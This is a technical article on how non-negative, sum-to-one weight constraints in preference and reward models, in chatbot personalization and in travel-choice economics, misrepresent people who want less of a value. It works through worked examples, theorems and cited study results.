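# Sign constraints in learned preference models and the people who oppose a value

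## How preference models turn values into weights

A preference model is a formula that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Researchers fit it to the person's past choices and use it to predict new ones, such as which train a commuter will take or which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots, developers train the chatbot to score well on such a formula. Many preference models describe a person by a short list of weights, one for each quality that might matter to the choice. Many also forbid negative weights, a rule called a sign constraint. This rule is often harmless, but it misrepresents people who want less of a quality on the list.

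Suppose two answers to the same question differ only in length. One user picks the longer answer, and another consistently picks the shorter one. If length is on the model's list of values and its weight cannot be negative, the model can describe the first user but not the second. Even with a weight of zero, the lowest the sign constraint permits, the model predicts only a 50% chance that the second user will pick the shorter answer.

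### Scores, weights and choice probabilities

A *value*, in what follows, is any quality by which a model scores options: honesty, brevity, comfort, another person's income. The *value score* says how much of the value an option has. The *value weight* says how far, and in which direction, that score moves a particular person's preference. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives the option's reward for that person:

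r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

An *opponent* of a value prefers the option with less of it, other things equal, and so has a negative weight on it. The term doesn't imply ill will, since a user who likes short answers may just be reading on a phone. A *signed model* allows weights to be positive, zero or negative.

Rewards become predictions through a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks option A over option B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

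P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the rewards are equal, the chance of choosing A is one half, and it rises towards one as A's reward increases relative to the other answer's. For example, suppose the two users compare a long answer and a short one, scored from 0 to 1. Both answers score 0.8 on accuracy, but the long one scores 0.9 on length and the short one 0.3. The first user has weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on length, so the long answer's reward is 0.85 and the short one's is 0.55. The difference is 0.3, which the formula converts to a 57% chance of choosing the long answer. The second user has weights of 0.5 on accuracy and −0.5 on length, so the long answer's reward is −0.05 and the short one's is 0.25. The difference is −0.3, and the chance of choosing the long answer is 43%. Accuracy doesn't affect either difference because the answers tie on it.

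These predictions are too close to 50% for people who almost always choose the same way. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) includes a rationality parameter, β, in the model, which multiplies the difference in rewards before it enters the formula. At β = 5, the two chances become 82% and 18%. At β = 0, each option has a 50% chance, whatever the weights.

The Bradley–Terry formula is itself an assumption about people, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cautions that real comparisons may not have the structure it requires. For example, no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits someone who mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even if negative weights are allowed. Opponents of a value pose a narrower problem, because their choices can fit the formula and only the sign constraint prevents the model from representing them.

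### The simplex constraint and softmax

The sign constraint usually comes with a second rule, that each person's weights sum to one:

wₖ ≥ 0 for every k, and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1

Together the two rules make up the *simplex constraint*, named after the mathematical term for the set of all such lists. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a method for personalizing language models. The method learns a few *basis rewards*, which are reward functions that all users share, and gives each user a personal list of weights for combining them. The bases are learned from data and have no names, but Bose and colleagues illustrate the general idea with one objective that favours detailed explanations and another that favours conciseness.

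*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies the same constraint to named values. It models the stated choices of 388 Swiss train travellers using three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The largest group its method found, about 262 people, had an average weight of 0.92 on comfort. The constraint is appealing partly because such weights can be read as shares of a whole.

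Fitting software prefers to adjust numbers that can go anywhere, so programmers rarely enforce the constraint directly. They let the software adjust one unrestricted raw number ωₖ per value and convert the raw numbers into weights with the softmax function:

wₖ = exp(ωₖ) / (exp(ω₁) + exp(ω₂) + … )

Softmax takes the exponential of each raw number, which is always positive, and divides it by the total so that the weights sum to one. With two values and raw numbers of 0 and 0, both weights are 0.5. If the raw number for length falls to −2, its weight falls to 0.12; at −10 it is about 0.00005. The second user's choices would keep lowering the raw number throughout training, and the weight would approach zero but never become negative. When reading code, it is easy to mistake a negative raw number for a negative weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply softmax to freely adjustable numbers.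 *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) computes the raw numbers from how close a user lies to each basis in a learned space, and its weights are also positive.

Besides making the weights readable, the constraint fixes their scale. Doubling every weight doesn't change how options rank, so a modeller has to fix the scale somehow. But this doesn't require a sign constraint. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) places the list of weights on a sphere of radius one, where the squares sum to one and any weight may be negative. Making the weights sum to one also limits the model's predictions. If scores run from 0 to 1, no two rewards can differ by more than 1, so without a β the formula can never give a probability above 73%.

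A better argument for the simplex is that, without it, no individual basis has a settled meaning. Once weights may take any sign, one can mix the bases together and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this drawback but drops the constraint so that one user can reward what another penalizes. In the simplest case, with one basis and non-negative weights, every user's reward is a positive multiple of the same function, so the model cannot include two users who disagree about it. Adding a second basis that is the negative of the first would let the model include both, which is one reason the exact geometry of the excluded preferences needs separate treatment.

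### Four people a fitted model may confuse

Under a sign constraint that rules out negative weights, a fitted weight near zero on length often means that the user is indifferent to length, but it can also mean that the user opposes it. An indifferent user chooses by accuracy and splits roughly evenly between longer and shorter answers when accuracy ties. A user who opposes length gets the same weight but mostly picks the shorter of two equally accurate answers, a difference that shows in the raw choices but not in the fitted weights.

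A careless user also splits evenly on length, along with everything else. When one answer is plainly wrong, though, a user who is indifferent to length rejects it, while a careless user picks it about half the time. In Freedman's notation, the careless user has a β close to zero. The sign constraint can also make someone with firm tastes look careless. When a user who opposes length gives up a little accuracy for a shorter answer, a model with no negative weights and no other value to explain the choice has to treat it as an error. If the model estimates β separately for each person, enough of these apparent errors will lower that user's estimate.

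The hardest person to recognize is one who understands the value differently from how it is scored. Every model of this kind needs a *grounding*, a learned or agreed rule that gives each option its score on a value. For the Swiss trains, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a route as more comfortable if it had both a shorter interval between trains and fewer changes. A traveller who finds a long unbroken ride tiring and likes to change halfway for a coffee would choose routes with low comfort scores for the sake of comfort. A negative weight on comfort would predict those choices correctly but wrongly describe the traveller as opposed to comfort.

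Distinguishing this traveller from someone who truly opposes comfort requires a second kind of data. The framework of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accommodates it by using one set of comparisons to record which option people think has more of a value and another to record which option they prefer overall. They assume that a society shares one grounding for a given domain, but accept that individuals may understand a value differently. In the train study, however, they derived the first set from the timetable and fare data by rule, so travellers had no say in what comfort meant. Their format also includes a code for indifference, 0.5, halfway between preferring one option and preferring the other, but the travellers' choices never used it because they had picked one of two routes each time.

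### Common scales and personal scales

Non-negative weights that sum to one come from decision analysis and are much older than language models. In decision analysis they exclude nobody, because of how the analyst builds the scores.

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives the standard method. The analyst interviews one decision maker and draws up a separate utility function for each attribute, running from zero to one. The analyst then combines these functions using scaling constants between zero and one. If the constants sum to one, the result is a weighted sum. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), the manuscript of what became the standard textbook, develops the approach at length. The sign of the weights depends on which outcomes are assigned zero and one. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility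 Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains that these reference points are the least and most preferred of the prospects the decision maker faces.

On such a personal scale, the simplex constraint follows from the definitions. The option with every attribute at this person's worst level has a utility of 0, and the option with every attribute at their best level has a utility of 1. Raising attribute k alone from worst to best takes the weighted sum from 0 to wₖ. That change cannot be a loss for this person, so wₖ cannot be negative. Raising every attribute to its best level brings the sum to 1, so the weights add up to one. For the user who likes short answers, the shortest answer scores 1 and the longest scores 0, so a positive weight correctly predicts their preference.

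The language-model methods use weights too, but they don't interview users to set them. A basis reward gives an answer the same score for every user, so its direction is the same for everyone. The sign constraint excludes people only when the direction is shared in this way. Letting each user reverse a scale would remove the exclusion, but it is equivalent to allowing negative weights. If s is the common length score, a weight of 0.5 on the reversed score 1 − s contributes 0.5 − 0.5s. The constant 0.5 appears in the reward of both options and cancels when they are compared, leaving a weight of −0.5 on s.

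Besides reversing, a personal scale can peak partway along. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) describes how the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde scored its own objectives. One attribute was the average level of degree among professional staff, from 1 if everyone had only a bachelor's to 3 if everyone had a doctorate. The firm's value curve rose to a peak at 2.25 and then fell steeply. Formal training kept a positive weight of 0.075 throughout, and the fall in the curve represented the firm's dislike of an all-doctorate staff. A single signed weight on the degree average could not express this, because value would have to either rise or fall along the whole scale.

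Keeney also faulted the firm's planning committee for setting weights without considering the range of each attribute, and the criticism applies to learned weights too. A weight of 0.92 on comfort is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the comfort scores vary. Personal scales don't solve everything either. Abbas gives the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, where the preferred thickness of the peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly. Similarly, a long chatbot answer is probably welcome when the question is hard and tiresome when it is easy. If so, one fixed curve per person is still too simple.

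Common scales are practical because they require less data from each person. Keeney's method uses interviews to build a utility function for every attribute and every person. Freedman notes that earlier work with shared bases found ten comparisons enough to estimate a new user's weights. Signed weights keep nearly all of this large reduction in data, since a signed list has no more entries than a non-negative one.

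### The weight society gives a person

The same algebra applies one level higher, to groups, and the two levels are easy to confuse. In *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, Keeney (1974) asks how to combine several people's utilities into one utility for the group. Under one set of assumptions, the group's utility is again a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to one, a result Harsanyi first proved in 1955. Here each weight belongs to a person. Either an outsider, whom Keeney calls a benevolent dictator, or the group itself sets the weights, and whoever sets them must judge how one member's gains compare with another's.

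A person can have a positive weight in a group's sum while putting negative weights on some values. Someone who would give up money to see a neighbour's income fall, as some participants do in experiments on spite, puts a negative weight on the neighbour's income. The neighbour still counts positively in the group's sum unless whoever sets the group's weights decides otherwise. Freedman's system separates each person's weights on values from the method for combining people's preferences. It fits a signed reward model to each person, has a "jury" of these models rank the candidate answers, and applies a voting rule to the rankings. Some of the simulated jurors in Freedman's sixteenth-century cohort have weights around −1 on equality, and their rankings are counted in the same way as the other jurors' rankings.

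A constraint at the lower level can still distort the result at the upper one. If the two users from the beginning have equal weight in a group, their true weights on length, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel, and the group's weight on length is zero. The simplex constraint raises the second user's weight to zero, which raises the group's to 0.25. The group then appears to favour long answers, though its members are evenly split.

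## Which preferences non-negative, sum-to-one weights can and cannot represent

The easiest opponent of a value to describe is a person who wants shorter answers. When a model has several values, someone can oppose one of them and still make choices that non-negative weights explain perfectly. The geometry of the weights shows when this happens, and that the two rules in the simplex constraint, that weights are non-negative and that they sum to one, go wrong in different ways.

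### The cone of allowed weights

Two signed weights can be plotted as a point anywhere on a plane, but non-negative weights lie only in the upper right quarter and on its edges. This quarter is a *cone*, meaning that adding two of its points, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another point in it. The simplex is a slice through the cone, the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With three values the slice is a triangle. Each further value halves the share of directions that the cone covers, so with eight values it covers one direction in 256. People's weights may well cluster inside the cone, though, when the values are things like accuracy.

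Suppose answers A and B have the same scores except on value k, where A scores higher. Everything else cancels, and the difference in reward is

r(A) − r(B) = wₖ(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)) ≥ 0

For weighted sums, requiring non-negative weights makes the same assumption about people as requiring monotonicity, which means that raising one score while the others stay fixed never lowers the reward. Raising score k by one point changes the sum by wₖ, so no such increase lowers the reward if and only if no weight is negative. If A scores at least as high as B on every value, raising B's scores to match A's one at a time never lowers the reward, so the model gives A at least a 50% chance of being preferred to B.

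### A test for a set of choices

A person who picks an answer that scores lower on everything has broken monotonicity. Opposition to a value can also show across several choices that each look like an ordinary trade-off. We can test for this by subtracting the rejected option's scores from the chosen option's, which gives one *difference vector* per choice. A list of weights fits a choice if the weighted sum of its difference vector is above zero. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* describes how each choice rules out half of all possible lists, and how the lists that fit every choice form a cone. Non-negative weights can represent the person's choices only if that cone contains a list with no negative weights.

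A theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville answers it. In the form that Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, gives, exactly one of two things is true:

- Some non-negative weights fit every choice.
- Some set of multipliers, none negative and not all zero, makes the combined difference vector zero or below on every value.

Take a user who made three choices between chatbot answers. The numbers are the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's.

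| The chosen answer was | Accuracy | Friendliness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate, less friendly, shorter | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| less accurate, friendlier, shorter | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| much more accurate, longer | +0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |

Each choice on its own fits some non-negative weights. But adding the top two rows gives (0, −0.1, −0.7), which has no entry above zero, so no non-negative weights fit all three choices. Those two choices conflict because, with non-negative weights, picking the less friendly answer requires accuracy to weigh more than friendliness, while picking the friendlier one requires friendliness to weigh more than twice as much as accuracy. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 fit all three choices, including the one where this person, who opposes length, chose the longer answer for the sake of accuracy.

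The two alternatives cannot both hold. If non-negative weights fitted every choice, the weighted sum of the combined vector would be above zero, but a vector with no positive entry cannot have a positive sum under non-negative weights. It is harder to show that suitable multipliers always exist when no weights fit. *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) proves this by eliminating one unknown at a time, and obtains Ville's theorem as one of 60 special cases.

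Gordan proved the matching result for signed weights earlier, in 1873. Signed weights fit every choice unless some combination of the difference vectors is zero on every value. The circular preferences mentioned earlier also fail this test, because their three difference vectors add up to zero. If a user's choices fail Ville's test but pass Gordan's, a weighted sum can explain them only with a negative weight.

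Passing Ville's test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose there are only two values, and a user supports accuracy and opposes length. If the user never picks an answer that is both no more accurate and no longer than the other, every chosen answer is the more accurate one. Putting all the weight on accuracy then fits every choice, and we cannot infer the opposition to length from the choices.

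### What each half of the constraint does

Real choices are noisy, and a single careless click can make a person's choices fail an exact test. Modellers therefore look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Bose and colleagues do this for each new user, holding the basis rewards fixed and searching only among non-negative weights that sum to one. A small example shows what this search does with a user who opposes a value, and separates the effect of the sign constraint from that of the sum-to-one rule.

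Let the two values be length and friendliness. The person dislikes length and doesn't care about friendliness, so their true weights are (−1, 0). Let d₁ be answer A's score on length minus answer B's, and let d₂ be the same difference for friendliness. Assume that d₁ and d₂ are independent and follow the same distribution, symmetric around zero. In this example, each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The person then picks A 27% of the time when A is longer and 73% when A is shorter, regardless of friendliness.

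The usual measure of fit is the average penalty per choice, where the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. With many choices, five candidate lists of weights compare as follows, counting a tie as half right.

| Weights on length and friendliness | Average penalty | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
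| (−1, 0), the truth | 0.58 | 73% |
| (0, 0) | 0.69 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 0.81 | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.87 | 38% |
| (1, 0) | 1.04 | 27% |

To find the best list under each rule, one needs the slope of the penalty as a weight rises. For weight k, calculus gives

slope = average of (predicted chance of A − actual chance of A) × dₖ

Suppose the weights must be non-negative. At (0, 0), the predicted chance is always one half. The bracket then has the same sign as d₁, because the person picks A less than half the time when d₁ is positive and more than half the time when d₁ is negative. The slope for length is therefore positive, about 0.23 with these numbers, so raising that weight above zero makes the fit worse. The slope for friendliness is zero, because the bracket doesn't depend on d₂ and d₂ averages zero. Since the penalty is bowl-shaped (convex), these two slopes show that no non-negative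 weights fit better than (0, 0). An analyst would conclude that this person is indifferent to both values.

If the non-negative weights must also sum to one, the list (0, 0) is no longer allowed. At (0, 1), the slope for length is still 0.23, and the slope for friendliness is the same, because the model predicts strong reactions to friendliness that the person doesn't have. Lowering the weight on friendliness would reduce the penalty, but the weight on length would have to rise equally, which would increase the penalty at the same rate. Since the penalty is bowl-shaped, (0, 1) is therefore the best list available. An analyst would now take the person to be devoted to friendliness. The model still predicts at chance, as it did at (0, 0), but its predictions are now confident, which raises the penalty from 0.69 to 0.81.

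Even if the weights could be negative, (0, 1) would still be the best list that sums to one. The true weights sum to −1, so the fit must add 2 in total, and it stays closest to the true weights by adding 1 to each. Describing opponents therefore requires dropping the sum-to-one rule as well as the sign constraint. With more values, the error spreads across the values other than length. If four other values behave like friendliness, the simplex fit gives each a weight of 0.25, and the opponent of length seems to have a balanced interest in everything else.

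A well-designed interview can lead to the same mistake. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* proposes a method that constructs each comparison so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining weights. The search starts from non-negative weights by default, though the paper recommends a range of −1 to 1 when negative weights are needed. Under the default, every question trades more of one value against less of another, so either answer is consistent with some non-negative weights. The person with weights of (−1, 0) always chooses less length and therefore gets more friendliness. The remaining region shrinks towards (0, 1), and the interviewer sees no contradiction that would reveal the mistake.

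For people whose weights are all non-negative, the sum-to-one rule is much milder. Dividing the weights by their total leaves every ranking unchanged, provided the total isn't zero, but it removes strength of preference. Suppose one user has weights of (2, 1) and another has (0.2, 0.1). If two answers differ by 0.5 on the first value alone, the users' chances of choosing the better one are 73% and 52%. After division, both users have weights of (0.67, 0.33), and the model gives 58% for both. The model also cannot describe someone indifferent to everything, whose weights are all zero. A personal rationality parameter β fixes both problems, because multiplying sum-to-one weights by any β of zero or more recovers every set of non-negative weights. It does not help with the opponent in the example, whose best non-negative β would be zero. Only a negative β would help, but that amounts to reversing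 the choice rule instead of the preference, and choices alone may not distinguish these two explanations.

### How extra components can undo the sign constraint

The exclusions so far depend on which values the model has. If it also has a reversed copy of a value, the sign constraint excludes nobody on that value. Let v be any reward function, such as the length score, and let −v be its reverse. A person with signed weight c on v can be represented by weight c on v if c is positive, or by the positive weight −c on −v if c is negative, with zero on the other copy. Either way the reward is cv. Conversely, non-negative weights a on v and b on −v give the reward av − bv = (a − b)v. Signed weights on v therefore cover exactly the same rewards as non-negative weights on v and −v. Eldagla and colleagues state this equivalence and confirm it on simulated users.

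If the weights must also sum to one, a + b = 1 and a − b can only range from −1 to 1. The model can then represent supporters, opponents and indifferent people (a = b = 0.5), but no one whose preference is stronger than 1 in either direction. Making v and −v larger raises this limit.

Reversing every value doubles the length of the list. But this isn't necessary if the components can be mixtures, since one extra component is enough. For accuracy and length, add a component equal to −accuracy − length. A user with signed weights of 0.5 on accuracy and −0.5 on length then gets 1 on accuracy, 0 on length and 0.5 on the new component:

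1 × accuracy + 0.5 × (−accuracy − length) = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × length

The same method works for any number of values. The extra component is minus the sum of all the others. Its weight is the absolute value of the person's most negative weight, and every other weight increases by that amount.

Methods such as LoRe learn their basis rewards from data, so the fitting procedure can produce a reversed copy if that improves the predictions. A simplex constraint therefore restricts learned bases less than it restricts a fixed list of named values. However, a reversed copy adds one more weight to estimate for each user, and a component like "neither accurate nor long" is hard to name.

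The training data must also contain opponents. If everyone in the data likes long answers, a reversed copy of the length basis would not improve the fit, so the model can represent a later opponent only with bases learned from supporters. Signed weights avoid this problem because a negative weight lets the same length basis represent an opponent. Kang (2026) shows in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that, with signed weights, the shared bases can be learned efficiently if and only if users' weights are diverse enough to cover every direction that could change which answer is best. Kang measures this diversity by averaging products of pairs of weights. Reversing the sign of all of a user's weights leaves those products unchanged, so by this measure an opponent is as informative about the shared bases as an equally strong supporter.

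### What signed weights cost

The main argument against signed weights is that learned bases lose their individual meaning. If V is the table of bases and w is a user's weights, predictions depend only on the product Vw. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w leaves every prediction unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. The data can therefore identify the set of rewards that the bases span and each user's overall reward, but not the bases themselves.

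For example, a model with accuracy and length as its bases makes the same predictions as one whose bases are accuracy plus length and accuracy minus length. A user with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in the first model has weights of 0 and 0.5 in the second, so the negative weight disappears even though the user's preferences are the same. Counting negative weights is therefore a poor way to count opponents when the bases are learned. It is better to compute the user's overall reward and check whether it falls when length rises. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues report only quantities that stay the same under such a change of bases, mainly the reward direction shared by the population and the direction for each user. They note that a suitable R could make a single basis appear as similar or dissimilar to a named concept as one liked.

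The same freedom causes trouble during training. When Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) fit signed weights on learned bases in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, either the bases or the weights tended to grow very large, which hurt performance. They traced this to the freedom in R and added a penalty on the squared size of each user's weights. The penalty made training more stable, but it cannot give the bases individual meanings, because rotating a list of weights doesn't change its size.

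The simplex constraint narrows this freedom but doesn't remove it. With simplex weights on three bases, every user's reward function is a point inside a triangle whose corners are the bases. A slightly larger triangle contains the same points, so its corners would serve equally well as bases. Matrix factorization, which breaks a table of numbers into shared components and weights, has the same problem. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, conclude that factorizations with only the simplex constraint are never identifiable.

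One remedy is to choose the smallest triangle that fits. For this to give a unique answer, the points must be well scattered and some must lie on the triangle's edges, as Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) explain in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. With eight bases, each basis must have at least seven users whose weight on it is exactly zero. These conditions are not enough when the data are noisy, so Barbarino and colleagues prove their guarantee for that case under a stronger condition on the scatter. Bose and colleagues' published objective for LoRe has no term for choosing the smallest shape, and softmax weights are never exactly zero. LoRe therefore lacks this guarantee of unique bases, and the simplex constraint alone gives them less meaning than one might hope.

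None of this applies to named values. When a grounding already fixes how comfortable each train is, comfort can't be redefined as a mix of comfort and cost. The signed weights then have a fixed meaning, as long as the scores vary separately enough to tell the values apart. The loss of identifiability is a reason to be careful with signed weights on learned bases, but not to forbid a negative weight on comfort.

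### Signed weights, reversed copies and ideal points

The remedies differ in which people they let in. The table assumes named values with fixed scores and no personal β.

| Model with K values | Wants less of a value | Indifferent to everything | Wants a moderate amount | Free numbers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex weights | No | No | No | K − 1 |
| Non-negative weights | No | Yes | No | K |
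| Signed weights, size at most a set limit | Yes | Yes | No | K |
| Simplex weights with reversed copies | Yes | Yes | No | 2K − 1 |
| Ideal point that may lie anywhere | Yes | No | Yes | K |

The best default is probably to allow negative weights but limit the overall length of the weight vector. This keeps the sum-to-one rule's useful feature, a fixed scale, without favouring any direction. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) places each user on a circle of radius one with axes for helpfulness and verbosity, so weights of 0.8 and −0.6 are as valid as 0.8 and 0.6. The circle gives every user the same overall strength of preference, so it can't represent someone who is indifferent to both qualities. Allowing any length up to one, instead of exactly one, would include that person.

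A penalty on the size of the weights has a similar effect, which depends on where the penalty pulls them. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize the weights themselves, so a user with few recorded choices ends up near indifference. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a population part and a personal part, and penalize the personal part separately. If most people like a value, someone who opposes it but has few recorded choices will then tend to look like a mild supporter. More data corrects this, but it does not correct the effect of a sign constraint.

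Reversed copies, such as brevity for length, suit an interface that shows weights as shares of a whole, since "30% brevity" is easier to explain than "−0.3 on length". But a user with 40% on accuracy, 30% on length and 30% on brevity has exactly the same preferences as one with a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and no view on length. The length and brevity shares cancel because only the difference between them affects the user's preferences.

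Neither remedy helps with someone who wants a moderate amount of a value, like the consulting firm in Keeney's example, whose preference for advanced degrees peaked partway up the scale. An *ideal-point model* represents this kind of preference directly by giving each person a most preferred point and rating options higher the closer they are to it. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the idea, and as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, political scientists have long used such models to represent differing preferences.

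With one value, let a be the person's ideal score. The chance of choosing A over B depends on how much farther B lies from the ideal, usually in squared distance:

(s(B) − a)² − (s(A) − a)² = 2a(s(A) − s(B)) − (s(A)² − s(B)²)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum in which the weight on the score is 2a, which varies by person, and the weight on the squared score is −1 for everyone. An ideal-point model is therefore a weighted sum with the squared score added as an extra value. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone with a = 0.5 likes medium-length answers. Someone with a at 0 or below always prefers the shorter answer, and someone with a at 1 or above always prefers the longer one. The model therefore covers opponents as long as ideal points may lie at or beyond the ends of the scale. It leaves out people who don't care about length, because no value of a makes the expression zero for every pair,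 and people who like both extremes and dislike the middle. Giving everyone separate signed weights on the score and its square would cover all of these people, but it would require estimating two numbers per value.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) brought ideal points to reward models for language and image generation. The system learns a few prototype ideal points, and in Model A each user's ideal point is a mixture of them. The mixing weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the simplex constraint now applies to ideal points. Suppose the only dimension is answer length and the prototypes are at 0.3 and 0.9. A user whose ideal is 0.1 can be placed no lower than 0.3. The model is then wrong about very short answers but still correctly predicts that this user prefers 0.4 to 0.8, which is a milder error than treating someone who opposes a value as indifferent to it. The real system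 also transforms the points with a neural network before measuring distance, so its limits are harder to picture.

PAL's Model B replaces distance with an angle and lets the ideal depend on the user's prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that these changes make the model a special case of their weighted sum of basis rewards. The arguments about cones and reversed copies therefore apply directly to Model B, and any preference for moderation has to come from the learned bases.

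PAL's results depend heavily on how much users disagree. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of generated images and simulated two groups of users, each with its own favourite filter. At the strongest setting, Model B predicted 95.2% of test choices, against 75.4% for a single reward model shared by all users. Simplex weights evidently handle conflicting tastes well when the model can learn a component for each side. But on real comparisons of text summaries, Model A scored 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five, so modelling several kinds of user added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because annotators in such projects follow strict rubrics that leave little room for taste. In the training set of a large image-preference collection, different users disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 shared pairs.

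*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested PAL on chatbot conversations selected for disagreement. PAL's accuracy ranged from 54% to 61% across two datasets and two sizes of language model, where guessing would give 50%. A method that learns a general numerical profile of each user, without an ideal point, scored between 55% and 58%. The margins of error were nearly six points on the smaller dataset, so the results don't show that ideal points predict real users better than other kinds of personal model.

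## Sign restrictions in studies of travel and consumer choice

Economists have estimated personal value weights for decades, mostly from choices between journeys or products. They most often weigh price and travel time, and nearly everyone wants less of both, so their sign constraint usually keeps these two weights at or below zero. This is equivalent to the constraint in the previous sections, since a negative weight on price is a positive weight on cheapness. It excludes people who prefer to pay more or travel longer, and economists disagree about whether such people exist and what a model should do when the data seem to contain them.

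### Mixed logit and the wrong-sign share

Travel surveys often record too few choices per person to estimate everyone's weights separately. The *mixed logit* model instead estimates how the weights vary across the population. The analyst assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, and software finds the mean and spread that make the recorded choices most probable. If w is a person's list of weights and f(w) is the density of such people in the population, the chance that a randomly drawn person picks option A is

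P(A) = ∫ P(A | w) f(w) dw

Here P(A | w) is the logit formula, which is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. The integral averages it over the population. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the same model to language-model alignment.

Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility, given the right distribution of weights. Train later pointed out that the proof doesn't show how to find that distribution. Analysts have to guess a family of distributions, and their guess affects how many people appear to have a weight with the "wrong" sign.

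A normal distribution of price weights always includes some people who like higher prices, because it extends without limit in both directions. Suppose the weights have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is then one standard deviation above the mean, so the model implies that about 16% of people have positive weights and like higher prices. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the share would be 2%, and with 2 it would be 31%.

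The 16% can appear even if nobody has a positive price weight. Suppose the true weights follow an exponential distribution running down from zero, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that most people care a little about price and a few care a great deal. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation still puts 16% of people above zero, because it is symmetric and the spread needed to cover the very price-sensitive people below the mean also appears above it.

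The estimated spread may also be too large. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) points out that people repeat their choices for reasons other than taste. Someone who drives to work, for example, usually has to drive home. A standard mixed logit gives each person fixed weights, so it can match this extra repetition only by making people's weights differ more. Hess and van Cranenburgh analysed 11,022 trips by 373 people and the vaccine choices of 2,147 British survey respondents. In both datasets, more than 90% of the improvement in fit from letting weights vary came from reproducing how similar each person's own choices were. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the spread, or the wrong-sign share it implies, is right.

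### Fitting both kinds of distribution to the same choices

The most common way to forbid the wrong sign is a lognormal distribution. The exponential of a normally distributed number is always positive, so putting a minus sign in front makes every weight negative. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) uses this for cost but keeps a normal distribution for travel time. A truncated normal instead cuts the curve off at zero. The SB distribution, which Train and Garrett Sonnier brought into mixed logit, squeezes a normal variable ξ between two bounds a and b:

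w = a + (b − a) × exp(ξ) / (1 + exp(ξ))

The analyst can fix the distribution's bounds or estimate them from the choice data. If the analyst estimates them, the data help determine whether the distribution extends past zero.

*Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models* (Hess, Bierlaire and Polak, 2005) compared these distributions on simulated decisions, for which the true preferences were known. The simulation used 4,306 real choice situations between air, car and rail on the Toronto–Montreal route. Each simulated traveller had a weight on travel time drawn from a normal distribution, with any positive value replaced by zero, so about 16.5% were indifferent to time and none preferred longer journeys.

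The table shows each model's results. The log-likelihood is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, summed over all choices, with its sign reversed, so a number closer to zero means a better fit. The value of an hour saved, in Canadian dollars, is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost.

| Distribution of the time weight | Log-likelihood | Travellers preferring longer journeys | Mean value of an hour saved | Range covering the middle 95% |
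|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | 0% | $70 | $0 to $192 |
| Same weight for everyone | −3,171 | 0% | $14 | – |
| Normal | −3,008 | 12% | $109 | −$76 to $293 |
| Lognormal | −3,031 | 0% | $120 | $7 to $590 |
| SB | −3,010 | 0% | $101 | $1 to $187 |

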